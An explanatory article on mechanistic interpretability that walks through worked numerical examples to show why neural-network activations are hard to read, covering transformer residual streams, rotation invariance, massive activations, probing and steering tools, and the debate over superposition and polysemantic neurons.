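# Why the raw activations of a neural network are hard to read, and the tools that make them readable

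## What are activations, and what do they look like?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by doing a lot of simple arithmetic. Activations are the numbers this arithmetic produces along the way. When somebody types a question into a chatbot, the program computes long lists of these numbers to produce its answer, and normally discards them after use. Anyone who runs the program can save their exact values to a file, but the values are hard to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls such lists "opaque to a human reader". Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out from them what a network is doing.

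Activations are hard to read partly because nobody writes a network's arithmetic by hand. A network contains many weights, the numbers it multiplies incoming values by, and an automatic training process adjusts these weights until the outputs are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change with each one.

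The smallest working part of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total to get its activation. For example, a neuron with two inputs might have the weights 2 and −1 and a rule that changes negative totals to zero. If the inputs are 3 and 4, the total is 6 − 4 = 2, so the activation is 2. If the inputs are 1 and 4, the total is 2 − 4 = −2, so the activation is 0. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Without the rule, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single round of multiplying and adding.

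### Inside a transformer

Most chatbots today run on a type of network called a transformer. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, is a convenient example because anyone can download it and look inside. It has 70 billion weights and was released on December 6, 2024, according to Hugging Face's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a list of 8,192 numbers in a table. This list is the starting state of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The text then passes through 80 layers, each made of two blocks. An attention block copies information between token positions, so that the position of "it" can receive information about the noun that "it" stands for. An MLP block (short for "multilayer perceptron", an old name for a plain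 neural network) contains the neurons and works on each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any point, it is the sum of the original list and everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

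A neuron in Llama is slightly more complicated than the toy one above. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes how it works. Each neuron takes two different weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate value and an input value. It passes the gate value through a smooth curve called Swish, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, then multiplies the result by the input value to get its activation. With a gate value of 2 and an input value of −1.5, the activation is about −2.6. With a gate value of −6 and the same input value, it is about 0.02, so the neuron is effectively off. The neuron then multiplies another list of 8,192 weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

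Most of the time, a neuron of this kind contributes very little. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which includes measurements on Google's Gemma 3 4B, found that a typical neuron's values are sharply concentrated at zero, with long tails on both the positive and negative sides.

### How many numbers, and what they look like

The configuration file for Llama 3.3 70B on Hugging Face lists 80 layers, a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide and 28,672 neurons in each MLP block. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the same figures for the 70B size. The model therefore has 80 × 28,672 = 2,293,760 neuron activations for every token, or about 2.3 billion for a thousand-token document. Reading the activations for a single token at one per second, without stopping, would take more than 26 days. The residual stream adds another 8,192 numbers per token after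 every layer.

The two kinds of list also differ in length, which affects how readable they are. Each Llama layer has three and a half times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so by the middle of the network, 140 neurons have written to the stream for every number in it. Elhage and colleagues expected activations in such a bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret.

A smaller model makes it possible to look at some of the numbers themselves. PyPI's *nnsight* page, which documents a software package for recording and editing activations, prints the output of the last layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". GPT-2 cuts "Eiffel" into three tokens, so the sentence has ten positions, and at each one the residual stream is 768 numbers wide. A few entries from six of the ten rows look like this:

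| Token | 1st number | 2nd | 3rd | … | 768th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0505 | −0.1728 | −0.1690 | … | −1.0687 |
| E | 8.7494 | 2.9057 | 5.3024 | … | −2.8677 |
| iff | 0.2960 | 4.6686 | −3.6642 | … | 3.2263 |
| the | 2.1537 | 6.8917 | 3.8651 | … | 5.9188 |
| city | −0.4460 | 7.4285 | −9.3065 | … | 0.5556 |
| of | 6.6286 | 1.7258 | 4.7969 | … | 2.0481 |

The row for "of" contains the answer, since "Paris" gets the highest score when GPT-2 runs that row through its final step. But a reader can't tell from values like 6.6286 and 1.7258 that the row has anything to do with France, a capital, or even a place. Studying the first column across thousands of sentences would not help either, because the individual columns of a residual stream need not stand for anything on their own.

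### Vectors, directions and features

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A vector of two numbers, such as (3, 1), can be drawn as a point three steps to the right of the origin and one step up. A vector of 8,192 numbers is also a point, but in a space with 8,192 axes. Nobody can picture such a space, but the arithmetic is the same as in two dimensions.

A direction is a weighted combination of activation values, pictured as an arrow in the space of those values. Suppose a layer has only two numbers. Two French sentences give (3, 1) and (1, 2.5), and two English ones give (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Neither number separates the languages on its own, because in each position an English value of 2 falls between the two French values. The direction (0.6, 0.8) multiplies the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adds the results. Both French sentences come out at 2.6, and the English ones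 at 0.4 and 1.0, so this direction separates the languages by using information spread across both numbers.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that the network's activations encode. Examples include the text being in French, the text being computer code, and the model being about to end a sentence. Much of the work on reading activations involves looking for directions that match features, partly because single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In Llama's residual stream, such a direction has 8,192 weights, and the model doesn't come with a list of features.

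### What an activation encodes, what the network uses, what it computes

Suppose a researcher has found a direction that separates French from English. This shows that the network's activations differ between the two languages. Whether the network represents the text as French, and whether it uses that information, are separate questions.

An activation encodes a property if someone could work out the property from the activation alone. This is a weak condition. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe on wav2vec2-base, a model of spoken language, identified who was speaking with 94.5% accuracy. This result shows that the speaker's identity is available in the activations, but not how much it matters there.

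Philosophers and neuroscientists have debated the same questions for much longer. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information an internal state carries from the format of that information. The signals leaving the retina carry enough information to identify an object, but only after a lot of further processing. In a rat's brain, the texture of a maze's walls might be easy to read off but not help the rat find the cheese. Baker and colleagues hold that a state can carry relevant information in a convenient format without affecting what the animal or machine does next, though they do not insist on one correct meaning of "representation".

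Asking whether the network uses the information therefore means asking whether the output would change if the information were different or missing. What the network computes is a further question, about the operation that turns the information into the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first causal relevance and the second causal role. Showing that a part matters establishes its causal relevance but not its causal role, because a part can matter in many ways.

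A model's activations can contain information that doesn't decide its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined a task with about fifty candidate answers and picked out the trials where the model answered wrongly. A probe on the final layer's residual stream, trained on just those trials, recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time in one condition, where guessing would score about 2%. The probe's score doesn't show how the model chose between the candidates or why it chose the wrong one.

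Even when a network clearly uses the information it encodes, the way it does so can be surprising. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition, which is clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network obviously had to use both input numbers, but researchers understood only in retrospect that it combined them with a Fourier transform, a technique based on waves. Checking that the activations encoded a 9 and a 5 would not have revealed this method.

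### Changing an activation to see what happens

Researchers can study what activations encode by recording them, but to find out what a network uses, they have to change the activations, which they mostly do in three ways. In ablation, they remove part of an activation and see what changes in the output. In patching, they replace part of an activation with its value from a different input. In steering, they add a direction to an activation to change what the network does.

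In the two-number layer, the French sentence is at (3, 1) and has a reading of 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablating that direction means subtracting 2.6 times (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (1.44, −1.08). The reading drops to zero, and everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. Patching means running the network on the English sentence, replacing its activations (2, −1) with (3, 1), and running the later layers from there. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction. Adding three times (0.6, 0.8) moves the English sentence to (3.8, 1.4) and raises its reading from 0.4 to 3.4.

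Real experiments do the same with longer lists. *H-Probes* (2026), a study of how language models encode tree-like structures, removed several directions at once at a chosen layer, had the model write its response again, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions, because deleting almost anything from a network may do some harm. A patching example in the documentation on PyPI takes the starting vectors for the words "Madison square garden is located in the city of New" and puts them in place of those for a row of ten underscores. GPT-2 then continues the underscores with "York City". The best-known case of steering is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic released in May 2024. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) recounts that Anthropic's researchers changed Claude Sonnet's activations without changing the prompt, and the model answered as if it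 were the Golden Gate Bridge or kept mentioning the bridge.

Ablation experiments can also mislead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that ablating the direction a probe had used does not remove the information the probe had read, so a model whose behavior doesn't change after the ablation may still be using that information. In every pretrained model it covered, the layer where a probe read a property best was different from the layer where ablating the probe's direction did the most damage, so the layer where a property is easiest to read is a poor guide to where the network depends on it.

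### Which tools answer which question

Most of the tools that researchers have built help them find what an activation encodes. Probes test for a property that the researcher has picked in advance. Feature visualisation computes an input that makes a neuron or direction respond as strongly as possible, which gives a hint of what it responds to. Lenses convert an activation from a middle layer into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes the simplest, the logit lens, which applies the model's own final conversion step early. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into a few directions from a large learned set, without anybody naming the properties beforehand. Activation verbalisers are language models that describe an activation in ordinary sentences, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that theirs cannot provide insight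 into the algorithms a model implements. Researchers use ablation, patching and steering to test whether the network uses what these tools find, often by removing or adding directions found by probes and sparse autoencoders. No single tool shows what the network computes. To investigate this, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a part supposedly performs, predicting which later quantities an intervention should and should not change, and then checking those predictions.

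## Why does an activation's meaning depend on the rest of the network?

No standard assigns meanings to activations the way ASCII assigns the letter A to the number 65 in a text file. The 6.6286 at the start of GPT-2's row for "of" matters only because later layers multiply it by particular weights, which a file of recorded activations doesn't include. With different weights, a different number in the same place could lead to the same answer, "Paris".

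Suppose a layer produces the activations (3, 4), and a neuron in the next layer has the weights (2, 1). The neuron's weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If we rotate both the activations and the weights with the matrix whose rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the activations become 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0. The same calculation turns the weights into (2, −1). The weighted sum is still 5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 10.

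The rotation changed the activation's coordinates but not the network's function, because it turned the activation and the weights together and kept the angle between them the same. So a reader who sees only the coordinates has no basis for concluding that (3, 4) means two things were present in similar amounts, or that (5, 0) means one thing was present and another absent.

### Where a transformer can be rotated

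The residual stream of a transformer allows this kind of rotation because the blocks read it by taking weighted sums and write to it by adding weighted sums. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, concluded from this that the stream's individual coordinates should have no special significance. But *ARO* (2026) points out that the model computes exactly the same function only if the token table, all the layers and the final conversion into word scores share one rotation. They all read from or add to the same stream, so any part left in the old axes would receive scrambled numbers.

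Normalisation means the weights must be adjusted before rotating. Before each block, Llama applies RMSNorm, which divides the list by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared value. A rotation doesn't affect this division because it preserves a vector's length. The root mean square of both (3, 4) and (5, 0) is about 3.54. But RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, and the result depends on the axes. Leaving the division aside, scales of 2 and 1 turn (3, 4) into (6, 4), for a total of 16, but turn (5, 0) into (10, 0), for a total of 20. Multiplying the scales into the weights before rotating fixes this. The weights (2, 1) become (4, 1), which rotate to (3.2, −2.6), and the total is 16 in both sets of axes. *ConQuR* (2026), a recent method for compressing models, includes this step.

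Elhage and colleagues tried the rotation on a trained model with 200 million parameters, whose normalisation used a single scale for all coordinates. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix connected to the stream. The model's error barely changed, and it changed much more when the same model was trained from a different random start.

The neurons inside an MLP block don't have this freedom, because their nonlinear rule acts on each number separately. For example, if two neurons have totals of 3 and −4, and the rule changes negative totals to zero, applying the rule gives (3, 0), and rotating the result gives (1.8, −2.4). Applying the same rotation first gives (−1.4, −4.8), which the rule turns into (0, 0), and no choice of outgoing weights can recover the 3. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) explains that the rotation fails for two reasons in Llama's gated neurons, because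 the Swish curve and the multiplication of gate value by input value each act on one number at a time.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the network's design or training singles out. MLP neurons form one by design, which is a reason to study them individually, but people may still not understand what a given neuron responds to.

Attention blocks allow some rotations but not others. The lists of numbers that an attention block copies between positions can rotate freely, but the lists it compares to decide where to copy from are more restricted. Llama marks each token's position by turning pairs of numbers in these lists through an angle, so only rotations within those pairs preserve the comparison.

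### Engineers rotate real models

Rotation is useful in quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that the network runs faster and uses less memory. With 4 bits, a typical scheme rounds each activation to one of fifteen evenly spaced levels, and the largest value in the list sets the spacing. The list (70, 3, −2, 1) gets a spacing of 10 and rounds to (70, 0, 0, 0), so three of the four numbers are lost. A rotation that mixes all four equally turns the list into (36, 32, 37, 35). Rounding that and rotating back gives about (71.4, 2.6, −2.6, 2.6), which is closer to the original.

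*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) did this to Meta's Llama 2 models. It absorbed one rotation of the residual stream into the weights and inserted another after the MLP neurons' nonlinear function, which the next weights undo. Changing the axes this way leaves the model's full-precision output the same but greatly reduces the damage from rounding, measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. With the rotations, the 70B model's perplexity rose from 3.32 to 3.33 under simple 8-bit rounding and to 4.14 under simple 4-bit rounding. The 7B model's perplexity was 5.47 without rounding and 8.37 with the rotations and simple 4-bit rounding, compared with 83.12 for SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales coordinates without rotating them.

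Newer methods search for a good rotation instead of picking one at random. *ThinQuant* (Makni, Lucas and Mazumder, 2026) found one for Llama 3.1 405B in just over two hours on a single graphics processor. So two copies of a very large model can give the same answers even though the numbers in their residual streams are very different, and knowing what coordinate 300 means in one copy doesn't help a reader interpret coordinate 300 in the other.

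Something similar seems to happen without anyone engineering it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from different random starting weights. A set of directions learned from one copy's activations rebuilt another copy's activations less accurately than always guessing the average activation would. After McCann used one batch of activations to fit a single rotation between the two copies, the same directions worked almost as well as they did on the copy they came from. The fitted rotations looked random. Nobody has yet repeated this on models with tens of billions of parameters.

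### Training can single out axes anyway

If the axes of the stream were arbitrary, each feature would lie in a random direction and spread over all the coordinates, so the entries of an activation vector would look like draws from a bell curve. Elhage and colleagues tested this with kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, which is 3 for a bell curve. In their 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far higher. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached values above 6 or below −6. When they rotated the recorded activations at random, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values had lined up with the axes.

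They then looked for the cause of the extreme values. Removing the axis-dependent parts of normalisation didn't get rid of them, and the rotation test was evidence against rounding error as the cause. In another experiment, they put a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers throughout training. The model learned just as well, but the extreme values now appeared in the axes that the layers computed in, not in those of the stream. This left Adam, the training algorithm, as the main suspected cause.

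Rotating the axes can change the update that the Adam optimizer gives the same network on the same data. Training relies on the gradient, a list that shows how the error changes with each weight. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 4), whatever the axes. Adam divides each entry by an estimate of that entry's usual size, so its first step is equally large in both coordinates, along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the gradient is (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes.

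Later experiments support this explanation. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with gradient descent, which took about sixteen times as many steps. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed around 0 with gradient descent. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) started with two copies of a transformer that computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention blocks. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam.

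In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale, training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. They used Muon, an algorithm whose updates don't depend on the axes in this way. The model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. They also changed the normalisation and the token table, so Muon may not account for the whole difference.

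This matters for current models because several developers have moved to Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. But Muon replaces Adam only for the hidden-layer weight matrices, so the axes of these models' streams could still be special to some degree. A reader would have to measure how special they are in each model.

McCann's result suggests that the effect has limits. If training tied most features to particular axes, separately trained copies should differ mainly in the order of their coordinates, but they seem to differ by a random rotation. Perhaps a few coordinates are special, while most features in the stream could lie in any direction.

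### The largest numbers carry little information

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, up to four values are far larger than the rest. The largest was about 2,600, while the median size was 0.2. These values always appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

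The model's accuracy depends on these four values being present, but the values hardly depend on what the text is about. Setting them to zero at the layer where they first appear cut the model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Setting the four to their average over many texts left accuracy at 68.94%. They work like a built-in constant, and one of their effects is to direct the model's attention to the tokens that carry them.

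The way massive activations arise illustrates why a number means nothing without the weights. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced them in Llama 3.2 1B to one MLP block near the start. At the first token, coordinate 894 of the block's input was 8.8, and every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. They then fed the block random numbers. Massive activations came out when they moved the largest number into coordinate 894, but not when they moved the same number into coordinate 0 or 1742, where different weights multiply it.

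A trained model can depend on massive activations even if language modelling doesn't require them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that changes to the architecture can suppress them without making the model worse at predicting text. However, they don't easily disappear as a side effect of other changes. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the massive activations reappeared inside it.

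### Some directions are barely read

A difference between two activations may also have no effect on later computation. The neuron with weights (2, 1) gives a total of 10 for both (3, 4) and (4, 2). Moving an activation along the direction (1, −2) changes both of its numbers but not this neuron's total. In a real network, many neurons and attention blocks take input from the stream, so few directions have no effect at all, but some affect the later layers far more than others.

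*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly the output reacts to small movements in each direction. In four models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the stream's width. These directions vary with the context.

The directions a model relies on are also not the ones in which its activations vary most. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that pushing along the eight directions of greatest variation moved a model's output about a fifth as much as pushing along random ones. In the last layer of GPT-2, one or two directions account for most of the variation, but keeping only the 32 most variable directions raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269, because the model relied on hundreds of directions with little variation. This can be consistent with the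 figure of 23 to 47 directions, because a few dozen may matter for any one input and different ones for the next, which adds up to hundreds over many texts.

People often start analyzing a large table of numbers by plotting the directions along which the data vary most. For activations, such a plot can show real structure in what the network encodes but still miss most of what the network uses.

### Size matters as well as direction

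Doubling an activation vector doubles a weighted sum of its entries, but not its effect on the whole network. A longer vector therefore doesn't simply mean more of the same feature, as researchers often imply when they call a feature a direction. RMSNorm removes the overall size of the stream, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both enter the next block as about (0.85, 1.13). The block adds the same amount to both, so its addition is half as large relative to the longer vector.

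Inside the MLP block, size has a different effect. The gated neuron in the earlier example turned a gate value of 2 and an input value of −1.5 into about −2.6. Doubling both values gives about −11.8, more than four times as much. With a gate value of −6 and the same input value, doubling both shrinks the activation from about 0.02 to 0.0002. Mao and colleagues proved that when one input coordinate of such a block becomes very large and the others stay fixed, the block's output grows with the square of that coordinate, or more slowly if the leading term is zero. Doubling the steering strength can therefore change the kind of behavior a model produces as well as its strength.

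### Finding the right axes, or doing without them

One way to read activations is to look for axes that the network fixes, such as MLP neurons and the directions that the final layer uses to score each word. In the rest of the residual stream, a reader has to find useful directions from the weights or from many recorded activations, and those that work at one layer may not work at the next.

The alternative is to use measurements that stay the same when the stream and its weights rotate together. These include the length of a vector, the angle between two vectors, the effect of patching a whole vector, and the result of applying the model's output weights to a vector, as the logit lens does. Ranking coordinates by size, deleting coordinate 1415, and comparing the same coordinate in two models all give results that depend on the rotation.

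Measurements that don't depend on the axes can still be misleading. Suppose two activation vectors with 4,096 coordinates both have a massive value of 2,500 in the same coordinate, and their other entries are unrelated and typically around 0.5. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is above 0.999. Leaving out the few tokens that carry massive activations avoids this particular problem.

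## Does each neuron stand for one thing?

The activations of MLP neurons are good candidates for single numbers in a transformer that have their own meaning, because the nonlinear rule acts on each of them separately. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run the network on many inputs, collect the ones that make the neuron fire (give it a large activation), and look for what those inputs have in common. If every neuron stood for one thing, researchers could read a network mostly by labelling its neurons one by one.

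Much of the early work of this kind was on InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. Some of its neurons were easy to label. The article *Curve Detectors* describes a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a different angle and together cover every angle. Edges and corners also made these neurons fire weakly, because an edge partly resembles a curve. The article reports no meaningful second function for these neurons.

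Other neurons were harder to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described one, 4e:55, that fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several inputs that seem unrelated to a human. *Zoom In* also described a car neuron that seemed to pass its signal to neurons for dogs. Olah and colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it, and they called this superposition.

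### Storing three features in two numbers

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. The 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition* developed the idea using very small networks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains it with two neurons that represent five concepts, but three features are enough to show how it works.

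Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, and the directions of features A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart. A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). When a feature is present, the network adds its direction to the activation. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. It then changes negative readouts to zero. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

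| Features present | Activation | Readout of A | Readout of B | Readout of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5, set to 0 | −0.5, set to 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, set to 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readouts are exactly right, because the rule removes the two negative ones. When A and B are both present, each has a readout of 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, their directions cancel out and every readout is 0.

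Superposition is worthwhile only if the features don't occur together too often. Suppose each feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, independently of the others, and the error is the sum of the squared differences between the readouts and the true values. Without superposition, the network could use one number for A and another for B, and ignore C. Its error would be 1 whenever C was present, or p on average. With superposition, the error is 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If each feature occurs in 1% of inputs, the average error is 0.01 without superposition and about 0.00015 with it, which is about 66 times smaller. If each occurs in half of all inputs, the average errors are 0.50 and 0.56, so ignoring C is slightly better. The two errors are equal when p is about 46%.

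Most things a text can be about are far rarer than that. Overlap between features also causes less interference in larger layers. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of around 0.01 in size, compared with 0.5 in the example, so a great many features can share the space as long as only a few are present at once.

This would make neurons hard to label. The second number in the example is 0 for A, 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C, so that neuron responds strongly to two features that may be unrelated. The three directions could have pointed in many other ways that worked just as well, so we learn nothing about B or C from finding them in the same neuron. Many researchers concluded that they had to separate the features before they could study anything, and they trained second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to do it.

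### The results of 2023

Two results from 2023, both recalled in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), made neurons look even less promising. For the first, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a rubric that went up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

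The other result came from an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI. A language model wrote an explanation of each neuron based on text that made the neuron fire. The model then used the explanation alone to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons were interpretable, or roughly 5,200.

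These results showed that people and language models had trouble explaining neurons, but not that superposition was the reason. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. The post gives several ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, and the simplest needs only two features and two neurons. Suppose the features' directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The second neuron takes the value 0.8 for one feature and 0.6 for the other, so it looks polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so the network can recover both features exactly even when they occur together. The neuron responds to both features because their directions don't line up with individual neurons, not because the network has too few neurons.

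### The cat-and-car neuron, six years later

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models. In the essay, published on October 15, 2026, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers, himself included, had misread the best-known examples.

He went back to the grid of images that make 4e:55 fire and proposed that what they might have in common is a V shape. A cat's face has one, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

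People can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so a shared outline is weak evidence by itself. The pool tables and snail shells are better evidence, because someone who thought the neuron was a mixture of "cat" and "car" would have no reason to expect either result.

Cammarata has since qualified the claim. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of October 30 still describes the neuron as detecting cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. A neuron that simply detected V shapes should fire about as strongly for a V drawn on blank paper as for a cat, whereas one that detects cats and cars because both are V-shaped could well fire more strongly for the cat.

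According to the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata claims that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this general kind, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. He suggests describing a neuron by what its objects have in common, such as "things that taper to a point", rather than with a group of nouns like "cats and cars", which sounds arbitrary.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that ran from cars to dogs. If the network had stored the car feature among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to combine those neurons to recover it. Cammarata says no later neuron does this. He never saw another circuit with the same structure in his own work and knows of no published example.

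### Retraining the network

The more direct test was to change the network. If neurons become polysemantic because the network has too few of them, a network of the same size trained on the same data should have the same problem, and a smaller one should have it worse.

Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of them were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a small version had one neuron that responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had several neurons, each for a specific kind.

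This is evidence against superposition as the cause in InceptionV1, although the percentages depend on Goodfire's own judgement of what is easy to interpret. It is weaker evidence about language models. A model that has to predict any text on the internet may need to keep track of far more features per neuron than one that sorts photographs, and superposition should appear when a model has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

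### Neurons with offshoots

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence comes from looking at individual neurons and following some of them through training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", and after that "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step follows from the one before, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches.

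Superposition and recursive generalization both make one neuron respond to several things. In superposition, things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, and a reader learns nothing from the grouping. When the cause is recursive generalization, a reader can learn which things the network treats as similar, because that similarity is why they share a neuron.

Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because the researcher hasn't yet seen the connection. In one large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. He decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words. In another case, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things until he noticed that it often fired when the word "boat" was about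 to come next. The software hadn't revealed this pattern because it analyzed only the text before each token.

Cammarata also gives rough figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, called poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often alongside minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

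Counting each neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately raises the score. In the example with three features, the second neuron responded to B on its positive side and to C on its negative side, so it mixes two unrelated features even though each pole responds to only one. There is a case for counting this way, since later layers can tell a positive value from a negative one, but it makes "one main job" easier to achieve than if each neuron counted once.

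### What counts as one thing?

A footnote in the essay says that the 90% depends on where one draws the line, and in large part on how weak an activation still counts. The Titanic neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Depending on the cut-off, it stands for one ship, a ship and some related subjects, or several things. The total also depends on whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing or two. In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, but he describes those samples as small. He nearly left the figures out, but kept a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one.

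Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. A neuron counts as polysemantic if it responds to things that a human observer sees as unrelated, so two careful people can disagree about the same neuron.

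The comparison with 2023 has a similar problem. thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The models and methods both differ. The OpenAI project tested whether an explanation written by a 2023 language model could predict a neuron's activations, so a neuron with one clear meaning would fail if the language model didn't spot that meaning. Cammarata's audit of Qwen tested whether a pole has one main job, which could be true even if nobody could predict the pole's activations precisely.

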